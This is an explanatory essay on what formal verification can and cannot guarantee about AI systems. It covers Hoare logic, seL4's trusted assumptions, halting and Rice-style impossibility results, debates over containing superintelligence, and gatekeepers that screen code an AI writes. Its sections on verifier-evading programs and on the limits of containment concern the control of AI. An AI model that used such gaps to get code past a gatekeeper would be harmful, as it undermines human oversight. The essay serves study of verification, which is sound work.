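# What formal verification of AI systems cannot cover: undecidability, hardware and specifications

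## What does a formal proof about a computer system establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a specification for every input the proof covers. It goes back to Robert Floyd, Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, who began to treat programs as mathematical objects in the 1960s. *Formal Methods for Security* (Basin, 2021) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among its industrial users.

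Some AI safety researchers hope to extend such proofs to AI systems. One research programme, guaranteed safe AI, aims for quantified guarantees about what an AI system will do in the world. This work faces three kinds of limit. No general procedure can settle certain questions about programs. The machine that runs a program is a physical object, so its behaviour can differ from its mathematical description. And the specification may not match what people want.

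### A proof by two cases

A specification states in a formal language what a system must or must not do. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave specifications a form that verification tools still use. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the precondition P is true before program Q runs, then the postcondition R is true once Q has finished.

One example is a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one. This is the first exercise in the beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function accepts any two whole numbers, so it needs no further precondition. The postcondition requires that the result c is at least a, is at least b, and equals a or b. The program returns a if a ≥ b and returns b otherwise. The proof considers each of these two branches in turn.

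- Suppose a ≥ b. The program returns a, so c = a. Then c is at least a because the two are equal, at least b by the supposition, and equal to one of the inputs.
- Suppose a < b. The program returns b, so c = b. Then c is at least b because the two are equal, at least a by the supposition, and again equal to one of the inputs.

For any two whole numbers, exactly one of these cases applies, so the postcondition always holds. This completes the proof, which covers infinitely many pairs.

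The third part of the postcondition is needed because, without it, a program that added the absolute values of a and b would also pass. Given 3 and 5, it would return 8, which is at least as large as both. The Dafny guide makes the same point with an absolute-value function whose postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 meets that specification. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

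A test, by contrast, runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked what it would take to test a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies this, noting that tests do amount to a proof if the number of inputs is finite and someone tries them all. A function of two single bytes, for example, has 65,536 possible inputs, which any laptop can run through. For larger input sets, Dijkstra saw no hope in treating the mechanism as a black box. One has to look at how it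 works inside, as the two-case proof does by following the program's branches.

### How a finite proof covers infinitely many inputs

Following branches is not enough once a program contains a loop, because the number of rounds depends on the input. Here is a program that sums a list:

```
out := 0
for each i in the list:
    out := out + i
return out
```

The example comes from Lean's tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each round. Here, the invariant is that `out` equals the sum of the elements the loop has passed so far.

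Before the loop has passed any elements, `out` is 0, which is the sum of no elements, so the invariant holds. Suppose the invariant holds at some point and the next element is i. The program adds i to `out`, so `out` now equals the sum of everything up to and including i, and the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, it has passed the entire list, so `out` is the sum of the list.

For the list 3, 5, 2 the variable takes the values 0, 3, 8 and 10, but the argument about a single round doesn't depend on those numbers or on the length of the list. Applying it once extends the result from the empty list to lists of one element, applying it again extends the result to two, and a million applications reach a million. This is mathematical induction, and it is why a proof of a few lines can cover lists nobody will ever write down. A 2026 course at the University of Washington compares it with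 bounded checking, in which a tool follows the loop for at most k rounds. However large k is, the result does not cover round k + 1.

The user has to supply this proof's invariant, a statement of what stays true through the loop, and Lean's tool handles most of the remaining work automatically. The proof is about Lean's natural numbers, which have no largest member, but real machines have a largest number. Hoare illustrated this with a toy machine that has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding 1 to 3 on this machine may give 0, 3 or no result at all, depending on the designer's choice. The list 3, 1 doesn't sum to 4 on any of these versions. The proof is still correct, but it is about numbers the toy machine doesn't have. Hoare proposed stating which kind of arithmetic a program relies on as one more precondition of its use. Software Foundations' *Introduction to Verifiable C* specifies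 a similar summing loop for the C language, with assertions that describe the contents of memory as well as the values of variables.

A theorem can also establish less than it seems to, as Hoare's own worked example shows. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proved that when it finishes, x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, with the remainder smaller than y. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never stops. The theorem is still true because it covers only runs that finish, as Hoare stated. Tools such as Dafny therefore prove separately that a program ends, except in loops where the programmer opts out.

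### Checking proofs, and searching for them

Hoare called his twelve-line proof of the division program "excessively tedious", and proofs about real software run far longer, so people leave the checking to a machine. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, the user gives high-level commands that build up a complete formal proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the result. A faulty command may fail to produce a proof, but a correct kernel will not accept an invalid one. The kernel does not check whether the theorem was worth proving. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

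Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, and a verifier such as Dafny's has to search for the proof. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. An article in Communications of the ACM compares the trade-off to that of banks, which annoy their customers both by accepting too much and by rejecting too much.

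In practice, designers usually give up completeness. In an example from the Dafny guide, a function returns x + y and x − y, with a postcondition that the first result is larger than x and the second smaller. Dafny correctly rejects it because y might be negative or zero. With a precondition that y is positive, the proof succeeds, but it covers fewer inputs, and callers must ensure that y is positive. Dafny also rejects some correct programs because it is "not 'clever' enough", in the guide's words, to find the proof. A user cannot tell from a rejection alone whether the program violates its specification or Dafny failed to find a proof.

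### From a human need to a physical effect

Suppose a furnace controller uses the maximum function to pick the higher of two thermometer readings, and closes the fuel valve if that reading passes a limit. For the controller to prevent overheating, the specification must reflect that need, the program must meet the specification, the compiler must translate the program correctly for the chip, the hardware must execute the compiled code correctly, and the valve must close when the limit is passed. The two-case proof establishes only that the program meets its specification.

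| Link | What has to be true | Its place in a typical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Need to specification | The formal statement captures what people want | Assumption |
| Specification to program | The program meets the statement for every input covered | The proof covers it |
| Program to compiled code | The compiler preserves the program's behaviour | Usually an assumption; some projects prove it |
| Compiled code to hardware | The chip behaves as its mathematical model predicts | Assumption |
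| Hardware to physical effect | Sensors, valves and surroundings respond as expected | Usually outside the model altogether |

Hoare described most of this chain in 1969. He expected that people would prove the program, the compiler and the logical design of the hardware correct, and that confidence in the results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He added the condition that the user's intentions "can be described rigorously".

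seL4 shows how far along the chain a proof can go. The project completed its first proof in 2009, from an abstract specification down to the C code, and the report on that work, *seL4*, lists the compiler among the things it takes on trust. On some processors that is no longer so, since an automatic tool now proves that the compiled code does what the C code does. Other assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* names about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The developers think research could in principle turn every item on their list into something proved. They add that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world will always be left, and that people have to check it by other means.

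In the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, seL4's developers report no functional defect since 2009. They report small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code, including start-up code. A functional defect here means a departure from the specification, so this record doesn't show whether the specification itself is good. The developers test the verified code partly to check whether it behaves as they intended.

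Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof as a machine-checked deductive argument about a formal model of a system. A proof alone cannot establish that a real device is secure, because that claim is empirical, like the claim that a bridge is safe, and depends on whether the model matches the device. They see much of a proof's value in how it focuses a security review, since the reviewer can set aside thousands of lines of code and spend the time on the assumptions.

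### Impossible, too costly, or conditional

The limits on verification fall at different places on this chain. The specification limit is at the top, between the need and the formal statement. The physical limit is at the bottom, between the model of a chip and the chip itself. The undecidability limit is in the middle and concerns whether anyone can find out that a program meets its specification. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Such limits are oracular, meaning that only an oracle would remove them. In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers an undecidable question.

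People who argue about verification often run together three claims that call for quite different responses.

No general method exists for verifying programs. According to Basin, nobody should hope for a push-button tool that always finishes and is both sound and complete for arbitrary systems. This is a theorem, so faster computers will not change it. It rules out a single tool for all programs, but people can still prove properties of particular programs, such as the maximum function, whose proof took two cases. Tool builders respond to the theorem by accepting some wrong answers, restricting the programs or properties they handle, or requiring human help, as when a Lean user must supply an invariant.

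A different claim is that a method exists but takes too long. Dijkstra's multiplier is an example. Testing all 2^54 products would settle whether it was correct, and the only obstacle was the 10,000 years this would have taken. Such limits change as hardware gets faster. A processor core that checked a billion products a second would now finish in about seven months, and a thousand such cores would finish in a few hours. But the same core would need around 10^22 years to check every pair of 64-bit numbers. For the maximum function, a proof removes the need to check every pair, but nothing guarantees a short proof for every program.

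The remaining claim is that a proof exists and rests on an assumption that may be false. If the assumption is false, the theorem still holds but may not apply to the device. For example, if the list-summing program returns nonsense on a machine that has a largest number, the proof is still valid because the machine did not satisfy its conditions. Murray and van Oorschot likewise point out that an attack can defeat a verified system without disproving the theorem about its model. People outside the field often miss this distinction. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although one of the top search results for seL4's proofs was a page from the project explaining that the proofs do not guarantee this.

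## What does the halting problem rule out?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Most of the impossibility results in the debate over verifying AI derive from his proof.

### Turing's proof

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, as a compiler does. Suppose somebody has written a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes and correctly reports whether program p stops when it runs on input x. Anyone could then write this:

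```
G(p):
    if halts(p, p) is yes: loop forever
    if halts(p, p) is no: stop
```

G takes the text of a program p, uses `halts` to find out whether p stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, `halts(G, G)` must return yes or no. If it returns yes, G loops forever, and if it returns no, G stops. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how `halts` works. For example, a candidate might run p for a million steps and answer no if p is still running. When G runs on its own text, it first calls this candidate, which simulates G for a million steps. The simulated G spends all of those steps on its own call to the candidate. The candidate therefore answers no, but the real G then stops, so the answer is wrong. A candidate with a limit of a billion steps fails in the same way on a slightly different G.

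If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts any other. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the set. Programs that stop are confirmable, but programs that run forever are not. If both were, one could decide whether any program halts by running the two procedures side by side until one accepted it.

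Turing's theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, which is a separate matter from what the theorem says.

### From halting to other behaviour

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953, proving that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, any property that is both semantic and non-trivial. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) explains both terms. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it always terminates, rather than its syntax, such as whether it contains a while loop. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

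The proof turns the halting question into a question about the property. Suppose the property is that a program prints "hello" at some point. To find out whether program M stops on input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w with all output suppressed and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" if M stops, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. A method that could always tell whether a program prints "hello" could therefore decide halting.

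The same trick works for other non-trivial properties, meaning those that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever in silence lacks the property, the new program behaves like one that has it once M has stopped. The new program then has the property exactly when M halts. If the silent program has the property, the new program instead behaves like one that lacks it once M has stopped, so it has the property exactly when M runs forever.

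Both conditions on the property matter in practice, and so does the phrase "for all programs". A tool can easily decide whether a program's text contains the instruction that opens a fuel valve, because that is a question of syntax. A tool that accepts only programs without the instruction guarantees that none of them opens the valve, but it also rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction and never reach it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about a single program, such as the one for the maximum function.

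### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021). They construct a program that runs a computation and then does a forbidden act. The program does harm if and only if the computation stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program was harmful would also solve the halting problem. Because the computation might itself do the forbidden act before it stops, Pérez-Acle has the program simulate it internally, with no outside effects.

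Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the construction but points out that engineers want to check particular programs, whereas Rice's theorem is about arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues extended their argument from arbitrary programs to a single AI system by assuming that a superintelligence might run any program as a subroutine. CSER answered that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

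The logic of this reply is right, though the assumption seems less unusual than it did in 2021. Language models now write code in general-purpose languages and submit it to be run. Pérez-Acle considers this setting, where an assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code alone whether each may run. The gatekeeper can still reject any program it can't check. Rice's theorem rules out only a gatekeeper that is sound, complete and always finishes.

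CSER also wrote that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. It takes very little effort to write one whose outcome nobody can predict at present. Here is Pérez-Acle's example, in which opening a safe stands for any forbidden act:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes: open the safe
```

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (for example, 8 = 3 + 5). Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved the conjecture. The program will keep the safe closed forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle let it run for up to a million steps, and the safe stayed closed every time. He also built a similar program on the false claim that every square is below one million, which opened the safe at step 1,001.

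The Goldbach program is a single program, so no theorem rules out certifying it, and a proof of the conjecture would certify it. CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs removes the impossibility but not the difficulty, because a particular two-line program can be as hard to certify as a famous open problem is to solve. A sensible gatekeeper would refuse to run the Goldbach program, even though it is safe if the conjecture is true.

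### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle requires the gatekeeper to back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, though finding it may take arbitrarily long. He shows that certificates can cover exactly the confirmable sets, because a machine can try all possible certificates in turn and accept when one passes. He then examines which verdicts certificates can support for three rules. The table's last column gives the kind of oracle that would decide each rule.

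| Rule | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never do the forbidden act | Yes | No | An oracle for halting |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No | A stronger oracle |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No | A stronger oracle |

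A certificate that a program breaks the safety rule is the number of steps after which it opens the safe. The checker runs the program for that many steps and checks whether the safe has been opened. Now suppose a program runs a computation and then opens the safe. A certificate that this program is safe would also certify that the computation never stops, and no system of certificates can provide that for every computation that runs forever.

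Nobody can confirm every leak of a secret. A leak is easy to confirm if the program publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other, but harder if it publishes nothing for one of them. Consider a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs some computation and publishes 0 only after that computation stops. If the computation never stops, the program leaks, because it publishes 0 for one secret and nothing for the other. Confirming the leak therefore requires confirming that the computation never stops. Compliance can be just as hard to confirm. A program that publishes the secret as soon as the computation stops is compliant only if the computation never stops.

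These two results depend on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees what a program publishes but not when, and can't tell a run that has ended from a slow one. If the observer also had a clock, the classification could change.

Nobody can certify in general that a program follows the response rule. A program could receive request number n, run some computation for n steps, then loop forever if the computation has stopped and answer if it hasn't. This program answers every request only if the computation never stops, and no method can certify that for every computation. Violations can't be certified in general either, because a program could instead answer each request as soon as the computation stops, and it would break the rule only if the computation runs forever.

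All these cases have the same cause. A finite record can show that the safe was opened, whatever the program does afterwards, but it can't show that the safe will stay shut or that the next customer will get an answer. Pérez-Acle proves that, for a rule about visible behaviour, certificates can cover all compliant programs only if a finite record, from a list that a machine can generate, settles each program's compliance. For people who write such rules, he points out that a finite record can settle "publishes a signed attestation before acting", so every program that obeys this rule has a certificate. However, an attestation may not be worth as much as the "never" it replaces.

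### What an oracle for halting would settle

An oracle that answered every halting question could settle with a single query whether a program ever breaks the safety rule by opening the safe. We would write a second program that runs the first and stops only if the safe opens, then ask the oracle whether the second program halts. The oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture in the same way, with a query about a program that searches for counterexamples and stops at the first one.

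The response rule is harder. For any one request, the oracle can determine whether the program ever answers it, but there are infinitely many requests. A search program could use the oracle to check each request in order and stop at the first one that never gets an answer. The original program obeys the rule if and only if this search never stops. But the search program uses the oracle, and the oracle can decide halting only for ordinary programs, which don't. Turing's argument also shows that no program with the oracle can decide halting for all programs with the oracle. If one could, a program G could use it to check whether G itself halts, then do the opposite.

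Pérez-Acle uses the logical form of the rules to show that no method using the oracle can decide the response rule. The safety rule has the form "at every step, the forbidden act does not happen". The response rule has the form "for every request there is a step at which the program answers it", with a "there is" inside the "for every". He shows that any question of this second form can be rewritten as a question about whether some program answers all its requests. A method for deciding the response rule would therefore decide every question of this form, including whether a program that uses the halting oracle runs forever, which the oracle cannot decide.

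Confidentiality is just as hard, because a test for confidentiality could be used to test for response. For any program p, we can build a new program that publishes zeros forever if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs p on request 0, then request 1 and so on, and publishes one zero after each answer. It publishes the same thing in both cases if and only if p answers every request.

A second oracle, which could tell whether programs that use the first one halt, would decide all three rules. Nobody can build either oracle, but the ranking shows that, even with the first oracle, it is harder to certify that something will eventually happen for everyone than to certify that something will never happen.

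### The safe program that a verifier misses

Since no system of certificates covers every safe program, any sound verifier must miss some. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one down. Let V be the checking part of a sound verifier for the safety rule, and consider this program:

```
q:
    for c = 0, 1, 2, ...
        if V accepts c as a certificate that q is safe: open the safe
```

The program q contains the code of V and a routine that reconstructs q's own text. Stephen Kleene proved that such a program can always be written. If V accepted some certificate for q, then q would find it and open the safe, so V would have approved an unsafe program, which a sound verifier never does. V therefore accepts no certificate for q, and q searches forever without opening the safe. This means that q is safe, but V can never approve it.

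Because q consists of V plus a wrapper of fixed size, a verifier of n bits fails to certify some safe program that is only slightly longer than n bits. Pérez-Acle built a q for each of four simple verifiers, one of which approves only programs whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The verifiers were between 64 and 409 characters long, and the wrapper added about 940 characters. No verifier certified its q, and none of the four q programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

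Adding q to V as a special case creates a new verifier, which misses a new program. The number of missed programs is infinite, but the theorem doesn't establish whether any of them is useful. The program q has no practical use, so nothing of value is lost if a gatekeeper rejects it.

### Gödel's theorem, and the people who trust a system

The proof that q is safe took a few sentences, yet V has no certificate for it. Kurt Gödel found the same situation in mathematics in 1931. A formal system is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same statement, and complete (in a different sense from the one used for verifiers) if it proves or refutes every statement. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* states that any "reasonable and consistent mathematical system is incomplete". Reasonable means, roughly, that a program can check the system's proofs and that the system can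 express basic facts about whole numbers. Gödel's argument needed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra condition.

For systems that prove only true statements, incompleteness follows from Turing's theorem. Suppose such a system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't. Then one could decide halting by going through all possible proofs in order until one of the two turned up. There must therefore be a program that runs forever although the system cannot prove it. The University of Nottingham's lecture notes *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem* point out that this applies to Lean too. If V in the program above is Lean's kernel checking proofs that q never opens the safe, then as long as Lean is sound, q is safe but Lean has no proof of it. Somebody who trusts Lean can add its soundness as a new axiom and prove that q is safe,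 but the enlarged system has its own q that it cannot prove safe.

So people who trust a system can draw a conclusion that the system can't reach. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a theorem about AI, which depends heavily on three definitions:

- A system is accurate if all its answers are correct. It may decline to answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
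- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The proof concerns a system A whose task is to determine whether a given program stops on every input. They construct a program D whose input is a program P and a supposed record of A's computation. D checks whether the record is genuine and ends with the output that P always stops. If either condition fails, D stops immediately. Otherwise, D runs P on the same input that D received and returns something different from P's output.

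If A is accurate, D always stops, because the only step that could go on forever is running P, and D runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. But A can never reach this conclusion about D. If it did, there would be a genuine record of it, and D could be run on its own text and that record. D would then have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. A therefore has to decline, even though anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that D always stops.

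This doesn't show that people can reason better than machines, because their proof assumes that A is accurate. If they are wrong about A, their conclusion may be false. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds surpass every machine, and critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from that argument and claim only that the three properties, as they define them, are incompatible. Their definition of human level is also very strict, because a single missed problem disqualifies a system that solves everything else. A verifier that misses D is still sound.

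Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to any property that Rice's theorem covers, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. This extension requires that A always finishes and that running A doesn't itself bring about the property. Giving probabilities instead of firm answers doesn't help either. For any system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities of halting are always within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains.

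### A limit based on complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a different kind of limit, based on how much information an AI system's behaviour contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity near a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

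Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and a policy as one string, which is compliant if the output satisfies the policy. The string's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. He proves that for any sound formal system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove of any specific string that it "is compliant and its complexity is greater than n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the string. This program needs only a fixed part and the number n, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. The program would therefore be much shorter than n bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. Gregory Chaitin published essentially this argument in 1974, without the clause about compliance.

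The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings above a given complexity. For example, a policy might require the string to end in 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. A verifier that checks the last digit certifies every compliant string, however complex. The system can't prove that a string's complexity is above the threshold, but it doesn't need to prove this to establish compliance.

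Hasan proposes to remedy this by attaching a proof of compliance to each output. If his conclusion were right, this wouldn't help, because some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach. The result therefore adds nothing to what Turing and Rice showed about verifiers.

### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Some advocates of formal verification argue the opposite, that any safe system can be proved safe. In a 2024 debate on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees "a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds for a system". In his view, formal methods are therefore "not optional", because if no such proof exists, the system has a flaw that a powerful AI will find.

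Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't contradict his incompleteness theorem. A model of a set of axioms is any mathematical structure in which those axioms are true. The completeness theorem guarantees that a statement can be proved from the axioms if it is true in all of their models. A safety property of one machine is a truth about one structure, and it may not be true in the other models, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof.

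The program q shows the difference. Let V check proofs from some standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also have models with additional elements larger than every ordinary number. The program never opens the safe at an ordinary step, but the axioms don't prove this, so by the completeness theorem the statement is false in some model. In that model, q opens the safe at a "step" that is one of the additional elements. No real run reaches that step, so the machine is safe.

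Pérez-Acle's result on the safety rule leads to the same conclusion without using models. If every safe program had a proof of its safety in one sound system, a machine could confirm that any safe program is safe by searching through the proofs, and he shows that no machine can do this.

If the axioms can vary from program to program, every safe program has a proof, if only one that takes "this program is safe" as an axiom. Such a proof is no more reliable than the belief that the program is safe. Omohundro himself discusses the risk of added axioms and advises keeping them to a minimum. For example, cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and if that assumption is false, many of their proofs no longer guarantee security.

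Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) gives an earlier, more careful version of the argument. It correctly states the completeness theorem as a theorem about statements that are true in all models. It then adds that computers have only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right for a machine with a complete mathematical description, because one can in principle list every state the machine can reach and check that none is forbidden, and the finished list is a proof. This reasoning requires only that the number of states is finite, so the completeness theorem isn't needed. However, the list may be far too long for anyone to write down. The practical argument depends on whether somebody has found a proof, and a system may be safe even if nobody has.

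Omohundro's design advice doesn't depend on any of Gödel's theorems. He thinks complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, and that developers shouldn't expose the public to a system whose safety they can't bound by proof. When a component's running time is hard to predict, such as a search that may never succeed, he suggests giving it a time limit and a safe fallback, so that the software as a whole has a provable bound. A gatekeeper can follow this policy by refusing every program that comes without a proof. It will reject some safe programs, including its own q and, until someone proves the conjecture, the Goldbach program.

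## Do undecidability results matter for finite machines and purpose-built software?

Advocates of verification have two standard replies to the halting problem and the theorems that follow from it. The first is that Turing assumed unlimited memory, whereas every real computer has a fixed amount, and every yes-or-no question about one fixed finite machine is decidable. The second is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems so that a proof is possible and verify only those. CSER gave this second reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, and Omohundro gave it to Andrew Dickson, a sceptic about formal verification for AI safety, in the 2024 LessWrong debate. Both replies are correct, but how much they help depends on how long the checking takes and on which programs people are willing to do without.

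### A machine with finite memory must repeat itself

Each bit of memory can be 0 or 1, so m bits have 2^m possible states. Memory here means everything that can change as the program runs, including the processor's registers and the counter that marks the current instruction.

A machine with m bits has only 2^m possible states. Suppose it receives no input while it runs, and its current state always determines its next one. If it runs for 2^m steps without stopping or opening the safe, which again stands for any forbidden act, it has passed through 2^m + 1 states, counting the first, so it has been in some state twice. From then on it repeats the same steps forever and never opens the safe. A run of 2^m steps therefore settles whether this machine is safe and whether it halts. Inputs make the search larger, since the checker has to follow every possible input from every state, but the search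 is still finite.

Even the Goldbach program becomes checkable in this sense. If it uses 64-bit numbers and stops after the largest one, it only reaches even numbers up to about 1.8 × 10^19. Mathematicians have already checked more than a fifth of these. A longer search would settle whether this version is safe, whether or not the full conjecture is true.

Most machines have far too many states for such a search. A machine with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory has 2^400 states, or about 2.6 × 10^120. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in its history. A supercomputer that had checked 10^18 states every second since the Big Bang would by now have covered all the states of 118 bits, or just under 15 bytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has more than 10^11 bits.

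### A proof can skip the states

These figures limit methods that visit states one at a time. They don't limit proofs that use the structure of a program.

Consider a program with two 200-bit counters, a and b, that both start at 0. At each step, the program opens the safe if a and b differ. Otherwise it adds 1 to each. A counter that has reached its largest value goes back to 0. The counters alone have 2^400 possible states. A test would have to run for 2^200 rounds, about 1.6 × 10^60, before the counters returned to 0 and the program began to repeat.

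The proof takes two lines. The counters are equal at the start, and if they are equal before a round, adding 1 to both leaves them equal. They never differ, so the safe stays shut. The equality of the counters is a loop invariant, like the one in the proof about summing a list. seL4's developers used invariants on a much larger scale to verify a kernel that runs on machines with billions of bits of memory.

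### One machine, or machines of every size

The argument about the counters works for any width, so it covers infinitely many finite machines at once, but no general method can do the same for every program. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the standard formal language for claims about "all" and "some" objects. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as the complete record of a run that ends.

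No algorithm can decide which first-order statements are true in all finite structures, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. If a program M halts, its run leaves a finite record of what was in memory at each step. One can write a first-order statement that is true of a structure exactly when the structure contains a correct record of M's run from start to halt. This statement is true in some finite structure if M halts and false in all of them if M runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether its negation is true in all finite structures would therefore decide whether M halts.

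Trakhtenbrot's theorem brings undecidability back without infinite memory, but only for claims about finite machines of every size, so the finite-machine reply still holds for any given machine. If the machine has m bits, the run of 2^m steps settles the question. The theorem rules out a general method that could certify any safe program for however much memory somebody might install. A company that has checked every state of a controller with 16 bits of memory still has to check the version with 32 bits, or find an argument that doesn't depend on memory size, as with the counters.

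### No shortcut works for every program

The counters are easy to verify because somebody can notice that they stay equal. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can find a shortcut like this for every program. He considers a safety rule with a time limit: the program must not open the safe within its first T steps. Anyone can decide this by running the program for T steps. Suppose somebody claims to have a faster checker D, which reads a program and a limit and always gives the right verdict. Then consider this program:

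```
d:
    run D on the text of d, with limit T
    if D approves: open the safe
    if D rejects: stop
```

If D approves d with time to spare, d opens the safe within the limit, so the approval was wrong. If D rejects d with time to spare, d stops without opening the safe, so the rejection was wrong. D can be right only if its verdict comes too late for d to act on it within T steps. Any checker that is always right must therefore run for T steps on its own d, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

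So in the worst case, reading a program in advance is no faster than running it for the full time in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden act. The program d is also very short. Apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number T, which needs just 20 binary digits for a limit of a million steps and 40 for a trillion. Each additional digit doubles the work D has to do.

A similar program shows that a checker D that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself have roughly m bits or more. The program runs D on its own text and does the opposite of what D predicts, this time with no time limit, so it needs as much memory as D plus a fixed amount. If D used much less than m bits, the program would fit into m bits and D would be wrong about it.

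Pérez-Acle also sets T to 2^m and concludes that checking a machine with m bits can take about 2^m steps. The proof supports this for programs with a time limit of 2^m steps, but those programs may use more than m bits. The program d has to run D, so if D uses a lot of memory, d does too. A checker with plenty of memory might still be fast on every program that fits into m bits. That depends on an open problem in complexity theory, whether everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. Most researchers expect the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

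### How often random programs cause trouble

The program d was designed only to contradict its checker. To see how ordinary programs compare, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% opened the safe. He then measured how many of these would pass a test that runs each program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if the safe is still shut.

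A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. Among unsafe 24-instruction programs, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Most unsafe programs opened the safe early, with a median between the second and sixth step for every program length.

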